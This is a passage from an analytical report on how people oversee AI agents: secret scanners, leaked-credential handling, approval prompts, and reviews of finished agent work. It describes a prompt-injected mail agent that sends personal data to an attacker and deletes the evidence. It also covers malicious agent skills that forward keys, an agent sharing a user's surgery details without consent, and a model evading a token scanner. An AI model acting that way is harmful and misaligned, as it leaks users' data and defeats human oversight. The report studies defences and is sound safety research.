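By default, contributors can bypass a block at their own discretion. Organisations can restrict this with delegated bypass, which GitHub introduced as a trial in 2024. GitHub's *Secret scanning's delegated bypass controls for push protection (public beta)* explains that it was meant for organisations where people were pushing many live secrets past the block. According to GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection*, organisation owners, security managers, people on a bypass list and holders of a custom role that lets them review bypass requests can still override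 a block themselves. Everyone else has to request a bypass, and the request expires after seven days.

GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection* lists what the reviewer of a bypass request sees: the user's name, the repository, the commit ID, the time, the file path and, for a push to a single branch, the branch. These details help show where the secret is going. The list does not include whether the key works or what it opens, so the reviewer will usually have to ask. If the reviewer denies the request, the contributor has to remove the secret from the commit before pushing. If an agent pushes through the developer's account, the request will show her name even if she did not know about the push.

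An organisation can also exempt an account from push protection, so that none of its commits are checked. GitHub recommends this for trusted automation that pushes often, such as a bot that migrates repositories between systems. A coding agent also pushes often, but its output is much harder to predict. Exempting its account would remove the check from the commits that a person is least likely to have read.

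### After a confirmed leak

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises people to revoke or replace a leaked secret, such as an access key, as a first step, and adds that this may be enough. Copies of a key are harmless once it has been revoked. Creating a new key without revoking the old one doesn't help, because the old one still works.

Somebody then needs to find out whether anyone used the key before it was cancelled. *I Leaked My AWS Keys to GitHub. Rewriting Git History Wasn't Enough* suggests checking access logs, database connections and the cloud provider's usage records. This is sensible advice, though the source is only a developer's personal blog post about his own mistake. The organisation also needs the results to decide whether it must notify the authorities.

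Cleaning the repository comes last. Deleting the line in a new commit leaves the old version in the history, so the owner has to rewrite the history, and everybody who has a copy needs to cooperate. GitHub warns that even then, the owner cannot remove the secret from the copies (clones) on other people's machines, and that it stays accessible in any fork that contains the commit. Old commits may also remain in pull requests and in cached pages that anyone with the commit's identifier can open. On GitHub Enterprise Server, which organisations run themselves, a site administrator can remove them from both places. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?*, a guide for researchers, points out that deleting the whole repository does not solve the problem either.

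None of this undoes the original exposure, since somebody may have copied the key in the meantime. GitHub therefore tells users to treat any sensitive data as compromised once they push it. A customer list or confidential memo can't be revoked like a key, so the only technical remedy is to remove the copies, which doesn't fully solve the problem.

Many owners do not revoke leaked keys. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found nearly 70% still valid in January 2025. In January 2026, when the keys had been in public repositories for more than three years, over 64% were still valid. The company says teams fear that revoking a key will break a running service. This is plausible, but the retest does not establish the reason. The sample also contains only secrets that software can check, and some of the keys may give little access. An alert alone does not ensure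 that a key is revoked, so a reviewer who reports a leak should also ask who will revoke it and when.

### Tests of scanners

Three studies from 2026 tested scanners on very different material. All three included TruffleHog and two included Gitleaks, both widely used scanners. Each study also included a tool that its own authors had built.

*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied secrets in bug reports and other GitHub issues, where people paste in logs and settings. The researchers collected issues containing words such as "key" or "token" and extracted candidates with 761 regular expressions. Of the 54,148 candidates they labeled, 5,881 were real secrets. TruffleHog and Gitleaks found at least 90% of the secrets in the comparison, but about half of their alerts were false. The IssueGuard tool, which adds a small language model trained to judge the context, found about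 93% of the secrets, and about 92% of its alerts were correct.

That advantage shrank when the researchers applied the same model to 178 popular GitHub repositories, where its precision on secrets fell to 51%, with a recall of 87%. About half of its alerts might also be false in everyday use.

They also asked 50 developers, testers and managers to submit ten issue reports each, five with IssueGuard and five by hand. The instructions told them to look for secrets, yet 66% overlooked and submitted at least one when checking by hand. IssueGuard flagged such secrets in the reports submitted with it. The paper does not report how many secrets each person missed, and some participants had earlier ties to the researchers, but checking by hand was clearly a poor substitute for a scanner here.

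Mishra's test set had 400 artificially generated keys of ten types and 700 harmless strings or lines of code. Mishra's own scanner found every key and raised 17 false alarms. Gitleaks found 80% or 90% of the keys, depending on how Mishra constructed them, and TruffleHog found 60%, both without false alarms.

Mishra does not rank the scanners on these results. Each scanner found either all 40 keys of a type or none of them, so the 400 keys amount to only ten independent observations, and testing more keys of the same types would not add any. Mishra's scanner detected four types that TruffleHog missed, and missed none that TruffleHog detected. If the two were equally good, a four-to-zero split in either direction would still occur with probability 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125, which is too high to rule out chance.

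The third study concerns what web applications send to their users' browsers. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) examined about 2,000 of one organisation's web assets, with permission, and found live credentials in 113 applications. The build process had inserted some of them after the last source-code scan, and the applications fetched others while running. Nine scanners then searched for 194 credentials from these applications. TruffleHog did best among the conventional scanners, finding 36.6%. Gorijala's own tool, designed for this kind of material, found 77.8%. None of the nine found the 27 credentials (13.9%) that a human analyst had added to the set.

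The real miss rate could be even higher. To build the list of 194, Gorijala had Claude Opus 4.7 extract candidates and an analyst review and extend them. Anything they both overlooked isn't on the list, so no scanner was marked down for missing it.

| Study and material | TruffleHog | Gitleaks | The authors' own tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: candidates from GitHub issues | Version 3.0: precision 55%, recall 94% | Version 8.18: precision 49%, recall 90% | Precision 92%, recall 93% |
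| Mishra: 400 generated keys, 700 harmless items | Version 3.82.13: precision 100%, recall 60% | Version 8.21.2: precision 100%, recall 80% or 90% | Precision 96%, recall 100% |
| Gorijala: 194 credentials from web applications | Version 3.83.7 with six added rules: precision 90%, recall 37% | Not tested | Precision 86%, recall 78% |

### Why the results differ

TruffleHog's recall was 94% in one study and 37% in another. The studies used different versions of the tool, but the way the researchers assembled their test sets probably explains more of the gap. The IssueGuard data included only candidates that had already matched one of 761 patterns. This left out secrets with no recognisable form, which makes the task easier for any scanner that works by patterns. Gorijala's list came from reading the material, so it also contains secrets that fit no common pattern.

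Recall also depends on the scanner's rules. Gorijala gave TruffleHog six extra rules for the types of credential most common in that organisation, which raised its recall from 7% to almost 50% on a subset of 129 credentials. The 37% in the table was measured with these rules, so a team that installed the same version without adjusting it would have had much lower recall on this material.

TruffleHog's detection rate also depends on what else is in the file. Some credentials have two parts, such as an Amazon access key and its secret key. When Mishra put the access key alone in a file, TruffleHog never reported it, but it always did when the secret key was there too. Across the credential types in this experiment, the detection rate was 67% for a credential alone, 83% when its second part was included, and 83% in a realistic settings file. A test with one isolated key per file therefore underestimates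 TruffleHog's detection rate. Mishra also had to switch off TruffleHog's live check of keys because the test machine could not reach the companies that issue them.

Precision depends on how many harmless strings in the scanned material look like secrets. On the artificial test set, Mishra's scanner was the only one to raise false alarms. On 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, it raised the fewest, with 10 against 61 for Gitleaks and 68 for TruffleHog. But one of the four projects was Mishra's own, which contains imitation keys for testing, and the scanner has settings that skip them. Without that project, Mishra's scanner still raised the fewest false alarms, but only slightly fewer than Gitleaks, with 10 against 12 for Gitleaks and 27 for TruffleHog.

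The same key can also go undetected after a change in the code around it. In two of the three scanners, Mishra found rules that recognised a key in its usual position but missed it in other ordinary positions. The projects' own tests had not revealed this because all their examples put the key in the same kind of place. None of the three studies involved an agent trying to evade the scanner, although an OpenAI model has evaded a token scanner.

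A published recall figure is therefore a poor guide to how many secrets a scanner will miss at a particular company. To find out, the company would have to plant dummy keys in its own repositories, logs and build outputs and count how many the scanner reports.

### Secrets outside the repository

Agents add places to search for secrets. Many can load "skills", packages of written instructions and scripts that teach the agent a task, such as collecting data from a website. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied a random sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials and ran the 3,156 most suspicious skills in an isolated environment with dummy keys. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 that still looked suspicious. They concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample,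 leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 through malicious design.

Among the careless skills, 73.5% of the individual problems came from debugging output. For example, an author writes a script that prints an access token to check whether the login worked, then forgets to remove that line before publishing. This is fairly harmless on the author's own machine. But when an agent runs the script, the software around the agent captures the output and adds it to the text that the model processes. A later question or a hidden instruction could then lead the model to reveal the token.

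A scanner that reads the repository finds no token, because the file contains only a command to print whatever token the user supplies. The token appears when the script runs. Chen and colleagues recommend that the software remove recognisable credentials from the output before the model receives it. Other designs keep the keys away from the agent altogether. An action log that includes tool call results will also record the token, so the log needs scanning and restricted access.

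In 76.3% of the affected skills, the researchers needed both the written instructions and the code to recognise the leak. For example, the instructions may tell the agent to pass the user's key to a script, which may then forward it to an address that isn't in the instructions. Each part can look acceptable on its own. Only 20.6% of the cases were visible from the code alone, which is the part conventional tools analyse.

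The study probably undercounts leaks, because it excluded every skill that contained none of its keywords and analyzed only Python and JavaScript code in any depth. However, its definition of a leak is broad and includes any exposure to a channel that the skill did not declare and does not need, so a token that reaches the model's context counts even if no outsider obtains it. The sample comes from a single marketplace. After the researchers reported the problems, developers removed many of the secrets from their repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks.

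People also leak secrets outside repositories. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data came only from tools such as Slack and Jira, where colleagues share passwords during urgent fixes. The company also found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It partly blames setup guides that tell users to paste keys directly into the file.

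### Commits written with an AI agent

GitGuardian's March 2026 report also found that, in 2025, commits naming the agent Claude Code as a co-author leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian sells products meant to address this problem, and the figures come from its own detectors, whose error rates it does not give alongside them.

The comparison does not show that the agent caused the extra leaks. People may use Claude Code more often for new projects that connect to many outside services, which need more keys. They may also be less experienced, since 54% of the developers active in 2025 had made their first public commit that year. If commits made with the agent are larger, they also have more room for a secret. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and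 push. Comparing similar developers doing similar tasks with and without the agent would give better evidence of the cause.

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in about 1.94 billion public commits, or about 1.5 secrets per 100 commits. This rate seems to count each secret separately, so a commit with five keys would count five times. The share of commits that contain any secret may therefore be lower.

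### What 1,000 commits look like to a reviewer

For a rough idea of the workload, suppose an agent produces 1,000 commits and 3.2% of them contain exactly one secret. A scanner with 90% recall checks them and falsely flags 5% of the clean commits. The 90% and 5% figures are illustrative assumptions.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit contains a secret | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| Commit is clean | 48 | 920 | 968 |
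| Total | 77 | 923 | 1,000 |

The reviewer receives 77 alerts, of which 29 are real, so the precision is about 37%. This may seem low for a scanner that is right about 95% of clean commits, but there are 30 times as many clean commits as commits with a secret. In general, if π is the share of commits with a secret, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With the same scanner and GitGuardian's general rate of 1.5%, precision falls to about 21%, and nearly four alerts in five are false. As a team becomes more careful with its keys, a larger share of its alerts will therefore be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help much more than a small gain in recall. At the original rate of 3.2%, it would reduce the 48 false alarms to about 10 and raise precision to 75%.

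The 923 commits without an alert still contain three secrets, or about one in 300. The absence of an alert is therefore fairly good evidence that a given commit is clean, but much weaker evidence that the whole batch is, and one working key may be enough to cause serious harm. The reviewer can also miss secrets by dismissing real alerts, which would be easy to do after dozens of false alarms. Dismissing one real alert in ten would let through about three more secrets.

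## Experiments on approving actions one at a time

An approval prompt usually doesn't direct the reviewer to a particular string the way a scanner alert does, so the reviewer has to pick out one bad request from a run of harmless ones. In 2026, researchers tested how well people do this when a single dangerous command was hidden in a long session, when the prompt showed more or less information, and when people set rules before the agent started.

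### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

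Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Each tester made one such decision, and the 95% interval is roughly 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance variation matters little here. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue probably explains much of this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say how the study chose when to make the swap or how many testers saw the command late, so the size of the fatigue effect is uncertain.

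About five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early on, when they were still fairly fresh, so shorter sessions would have left most of the problem unsolved.

The testers may have performed worse than developers would at work, because they had no code or passwords of their own at stake and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The testers' level of experience is unclear too. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", while Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's blog post about the announcement, reproduces a chart caption that calls them "paid developers".

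Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 5% of harmless commands out of caution or by mistake, the 5% refusal rate late in a session would be no better than chance.

The article also doesn't list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was or how many would have sent data anywhere. Anthropic's automated reviewer targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the experiment defined "dangerous" as broadly, many of the commands may have deleted files. The article gives no separate result for exfiltration.

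The company also had an interest in the outcome. It published the result while announcing that an automated reviewer, which blocked far more of the same commands, would replace most approval prompts, and a poor human score supports that decision. Willison finds it believable that constantly asking people to confirm actions does not lead to safe behaviour. He calls for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection, and the human result should be independently checked as well.

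A browser game gives a rough idea of how much the type of command affects whether reviewers miss a threat. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the disk. They missed 33.4% of the commands that sent data to unknown servers or ran untrusted code, and 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, for example by opening a file of cloud credentials.

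Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and the history just above the prompt showed that this script would send its output to an outside server. Players also blocked a lot of harmless work. For example, they refused 59% of the agent's requests to fetch packages from a company's internal server.

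This was a game in which the volunteers had been warned about threats and about 34% of the commands were threats, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary work. The comparison between types of command is more useful, though it is based on only 37 threatening commands. If Anthropic's testers followed the same pattern, their refusal rate for exfiltration alone would be below 13.6%.

### More information on the prompt

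Hossain and colleagues varied what the reviewer could see. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six requests were legitimate, and the other six broke the user's restrictions, some only because of earlier steps, as in the invoice example.

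| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

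The last interface shows in one place what the pending action would do, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It links this description to the logged events it is based on, and the reviewer decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

A prompt could reduce unsafe approvals simply by making people suspicious of everything. The legitimate approvals in the table did fall, by about 6 percentage points from top to bottom, but unsafe approvals fell by about 31. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to refuse with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

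d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of unsafe requests that people refuse, F is the share of legitimate requests that they refuse, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who refuses both kinds at the same rate scores 0. For the short description, H is 45.0% and F is 8.3%, so d′ is about 1.26. It rises to about 1.45, 1.60 and 1.77 for the other interfaces. This calculation is rough because it treats each group of 20 volunteers as one person, but it suggests that the volunteers did get better at recognising unsafe requests.

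Most of the improvement came from extra facts. The last two interfaces showed the same facts in different arrangements, and the effect of that change is much less certain. The volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the chronological log and 29 of 120 with the organised version. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the approval rate fell by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The organised version may have helped a great deal or not at all. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and did not preregister it, meaning that they did not publicly commit to it before collecting the data.

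The evidence on speed is slightly stronger. Decisions took about 5.4 seconds less with the organised version, but the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds less) barely excludes zero.

The first two interfaces also left out the user's original restriction. A reviewer who set the task herself may remember it, so she could do better with a plain prompt than these volunteers did, at least early in a session.

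Organising the evidence did not help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain through several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with each version. Even with the organised version, they approved 7 of the 40 requests whose violation was visible in the call itself. The experiment supplied correct statements about each action's consequence, so it does not show whether people would notice a wrong one.

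Volunteers with the plain prompt had little idea which of their decisions were sound. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, was 0.210, close to the 0.25 they would have scored by declaring 50% confidence every time. With the organised version, the score was 0.143.

Better prompts take longer to review. At the median speeds, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the organised version. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends heavily on how common unsafe requests are. If one request in 100 were unsafe and the approval rates stayed the same, reviewers using the organised version would refuse about 19 more legitimate requests and spend roughly an extra hour and a half reviewing for each additional unsafe request they stopped.

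### Rules set in advance

People might do better if they decide before the agent presents a finished proposal. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and seven were what Yan calls overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

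A group of 34 people approved or denied every action. Another group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. "Ask" meant that the assistant would stop for a decision each time. (The remaining 44 saw prompts only for actions that an automated reviewer had passed on to them.)

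People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 39.6% in the group with rules. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1.

Part of the explanation is that most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The group faced 245 overreach actions, of which the rules automatically blocked 31 and allowed 15. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133 of them. Nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead therefore did so because a participant clicked "allow" at the time.

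People who set rules approved 67% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40% for people who decided everything case by case. "Ask" rules explain why setting rules didn't help, but not why it made things worse. If these rules only postponed the decision, the two groups should have approved at about the same rate.

| Overreach action | Approved when people decided every action | Approved when an "ask" rule produced a prompt |
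|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
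| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

The totals of 40% and 67% cover different mixes of actions. The group with rules saw fewer prompts about private information because ten people had chosen "never" for that category. The participants who still got these prompts were probably more permissive. Yan's adjustment for the mix of actions leaves a gap of 26.4 points, but it cannot correct for this difference in permissiveness.

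Counting the final outcome of every action, including those decided automatically, avoids the problem. By this count, 60% of overreach went ahead with rules and 40% without. Selection may have widened the gap at the prompts, but it cannot explain the remaining 20-point gap.

Yan's data do not establish the reason, but participants may have felt that their rules already protected them and treated each prompt as a formality. Their stated wishes were also not very firm. Before the task, participants answered questions about similar actions, and those who said "never" to an action approved it in 24 of the 56 cases where they later received a prompt for it. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so those with rules did not notice that they were less well protected.

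Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. The user has the authority to extend the task, and a person who lets the assistant phone the airport has probably decided the call is useful. Posting travel plans in public is closer to a leak, because it tells strangers when the user will be away from home. When people decided everything case by case, they refused this action more often than any other, yet nearly half of those prompted under an "ask" rule approved it.

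The study has other weaknesses. The simulation put no real money or data at risk. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment had finished. Excluding them left only 16 people in that group, but the difference was similar, at 25.0 points.

The prompts took far less time than those in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. People who decided every action spent about 8 seconds on each prompt, and those with rules spent about 9. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but writing them took about half a minute. The rules did not reliably shorten the total time. The adjusted estimate was 12.9 seconds shorter with rules, with an interval from 46.3 seconds shorter to 20.6 seconds longer.

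A rule can protect data only if it settles whether an action is allowed before the prompt appears. "Never" rules do this, but over the whole day they also blocked 11 actions that the participants' own tasks required. Yan suggests narrower rules, which the study did not test, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient but still asks about new recipients.

### What each design isolates

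| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests per person | 1 in a session of ordinary prompts | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Difference under study | How far into the session the command appeared | Information and its organisation | Deciding at the prompt or setting rules first |
| Bad requests refused or blocked | 13.6% | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the interface | 59.6% deciding each action, 39.6% with rules |
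| Legitimate requests refused | Not published | 8.3% to 14.2% | 5.9% when deciding each action |

Anthropic's experiment was closest to everyday conditions in that dangerous commands were rare and nobody warned the testers about them. However, no comparison group saw dangerous commands often, so the experiment cannot show how much of the low refusal rate was due to their rarity. Hossain and colleagues best isolated the effect of how information is organised, because their last two interfaces contained the same facts. Yan changed when people made the decision, but the groups also saw different numbers of prompts and set rules for whole categories, so Yan treats the result as a comparison of complete designs.

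Other research suggests that rarity strongly affects how often people miss what they are looking for. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* summarises work on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag. People, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss a much larger share of targets as targets become rare, and researchers have found this effect hard to reduce. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) finds the same pattern among people who label data. They missed fewer cases and raised more false alarms as the event they were looking for became more common.

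This pattern would arise if people kept the same ability to tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones, as measured by d′, but became less willing to refuse. The volunteers who saw only a short description had a d′ of 1.26, refusing 8.3% of legitimate requests and 45.0% of unsafe ones. If unsafe requests were rare and these volunteers came to refuse only 3% of legitimate requests, they would catch about 27% of unsafe ones at the same d′. If they refused only 1% of legitimate requests, they would catch about 14% of unsafe ones, close to Anthropic's result of 13.6%. This doesn't establish the ability of Anthropic's testers, because their false-alarm rate is unknown, but it shows that people of equal ability could catch 45% of unsafe requests in one setting and 13.6% in another.

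A second opinion can also be less useful when positive cases are rare. In one of the labelling studies, people missed more than half of the positive cases when only 10% of items were positive, and combining more judgements did not reduce the misses. Anthropic's figure illustrates why. If three reviewers each had an independent 13.6% chance of refusing a dangerous command, a majority would refuse it only about 5% of the time, but at least one would refuse it about 35% of the time. An organisation that asks several people to approve a transfer should therefore let any one of them stop it, and accept that more legitimate transfers will be stopped too.

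For these reasons, the three experiments cannot be averaged into a single rate at which people approve bad actions. Anthropic's 86.4% is for clearly dangerous commands that testers did not expect. The 55.0% from Hossain and colleagues is for breaches of a restriction that the prompt did not show, in a session where half of the requests were bad. Yan's 40% includes phone calls that the user may have welcomed. Their average would change with the number of airport calls in the script and would not describe any reviewer's actual work.

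### An experiment on exfiltration alone

None of these experiments measures how often a person stops data from leaving when the transfer is rare, looks ordinary and matters to them. A study of that question would need bad requests that all send data somewhere unauthorised. It would also need to report separate results for a visible key in a web address, a wrong recipient and a file whose origin is shown only in the log. Each bad request would need a legitimate counterpart that looks as similar as possible, such as the same push to a private repository, because otherwise participants could score well by refusing every push.

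Participants would have to work on a project, ideally their own, for long enough to know what is confidential in it, with dummy credentials replacing the real ones. Researchers could vary how often a bad request appears, for example one in 20 prompts for some participants and one in 200 for others. They would also have to place the bad request at random and keep each participant in the study until it appeared, so that a decline in detection over the session reflected fatigue and not careful participants leaving early.

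A study that told people about each mistake would probably overstate how well they do in everyday use, because an error message can make people more alert for a while, and most real leaks produce no visible sign at the time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect.

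Such a study would also have to be large, because each participant would make very few useful decisions if bad requests were rare. Suppose each participant sees one unsafe request, and a better prompt lowers unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, as in the raw results for the two log-based interfaces. The researchers would need about 460 people per interface for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per interface, and each person saw six unsafe requests.

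## Experiments on checking finished work

A reviewer who checks an agent's work after a run can take their time and, in principle, see every step. But no prompt marks the step that matters, and any leak has already happened. Three studies from 2026 tested whether people notice problems at this stage, but only one included data theft. The other two concern faulty code and wrong answers, so they apply to exfiltration only by analogy.

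### A mail agent that steals data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people complete everyday and professional tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Each person did three of nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip, and did not know that the study was about security. In trial runs with the same model, the attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant had a successful attack to find.

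In the mail scenario, participants reviewed and answered messages in a working webmail program. One message contained an attacker's instructions. The agent collected personal information from other emails, sent it to the attacker in a reply, and then deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply.

The paper's abstract gives the share of people who noticed an attack as 8.6%, while its introduction gives 2.7%. Both figures come from the group with the weakest warning, a notice shown once at the start. The 8.6% are those who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked if they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and the 2.7% are those who also described the attack correctly. Across all three groups, two of which had stronger warnings, 14.1% noticed something.

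These rates seem to be per task rather than per person. Li and colleagues classify 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks.

Among participants given the one-time notice in the mail scenario, 9.3% noticed something. The share who understood that the agent had stolen data was probably lower, because the 9.3% includes people who were unsure or suspected something else. Every scenario contained an attack, so the study doesn't show how often people would have reported something odd about an honest agent.

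It would be unfair to blame the low figure on carelessness alone, because even a careful reading of the mailbox might have revealed nothing after the agent deleted the two messages. A record of outgoing mail that the agent could not edit would have contained the reply and the attacker's address.

In a second scenario, data leaked although no attacker was involved. A secretary agent booked a medical appointment and then a flight, and it copied information about the user's recent heart surgery into the "special requirements" field of the flight booking. The airline was the right recipient for a booking, but the user had not agreed to share that information with it. In this case, anyone who thought to read that field could see the leak in the booking itself.

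### Warnings and the cost of checking

The second group in the study saw a small reminder beside every response from the agent. The third got an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. With the reminder, 20.0% noticed something, and with the alert, 25.0% did. The share who described the attack correctly was apparently 17.2% with the alert, compared with 2.7% for the one-time notice. (The paper calls both of these perception rates at one point, but they do not match the perception rates in its results table.)

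Only 24% of those who got the one-time notice said they had seen it, which helps explain why it had so little effect. The alert was much harder to miss, but people who got it still reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of cases. The alert also depends on software that can recognise suspicious output.

The effect of the alert varied a great deal between tasks:

| Scenario | What the compromised agent did | Noticed with a one-time notice | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
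|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Disabled its search tool and invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Put an odd spelling in the letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Trip planning | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Sent personal information to an attacker and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how much effort checking takes. Someone who gets an alert about a cover letter can reread the letter and find "Universität" where "University" should be. Someone who gets an alert about a mailbox has much more to search. The explanation is sensible, but the scenarios differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not vary the effort of checking within a single task.

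The groups were also small. The paper lists their sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in the text but as 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. If the tables are right, about 20 people saw each scenario with the alert, and the 15% in the mail scenario would be three people. The rise from 9.3% could therefore easily be due to chance.

Participants who missed an attack often said they trusted AI systems more afterwards, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One, who worked in IT, said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". A company that adds warnings to its agent could therefore make users less worried about attacks even though they still miss nearly as many.

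The researchers attribute much of the failure to absorption in the task. One participant said they missed the risk alerts because they were focused on solving the problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that narrowed attention can also affect people who watch an agent live as it uses manipulative websites.

### Three kinds of oversight

The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had better evidence than the mail users because they could read the agent's code, run it with their own inputs and ask the agent about it. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's first solution contained a silent defect, meaning one that the automatic checks did not catch. In two others, the first solution had a defect that the checks did catch, and in the remaining two it had none. The researchers had told participants that the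 checks covered only basic functions.

The study separates three things that people tend to lump together as "oversight":

| Kind of oversight | What it means | How the researchers measured it | Result for silent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they have checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 | In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix the defect, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 |
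| Behavioural | What they visibly do to check the agent's work | Reading code, running extra tests, rereading the requirements, questioning the agent | Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of 71 tasks |
| Effective | Whether they find and correct the defect | Fixed or not fixed | Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%) |

These participants made visible checks in 92% of the tasks but fixed the defect in fewer than half of those tasks. Counting visible checks would therefore overstate how well they supervised the agent.

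In one task, for example, the agent had to write code that adds up a customer's approved charges and subtracts refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge did not necessarily expose the mistake. A participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen it at once, because the program would have returned a balance of $50 instead of zero.

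The researchers traced each of the 71 tasks to the point where checking succeeded or broke down:

- In six, participants relied on the required automatic check alone.
- In 23, they checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its solution.
- In five, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.
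- In four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.
- In 28, they fixed it, 26 times after a test or inspection aimed at the task's requirements.

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never obtained the evidence that would have revealed the defect. When a check aimed at the task's requirements did produce that evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. Most participants could interpret the right evidence, but many did not know what to look for.

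Giving everyone the right test might not raise detection to 30 in 35, because the people who thought of the right test may have been better programmers, and some defects were easier than others. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in a task about overlapping class times, where the mistake was one wrong comparison sign.

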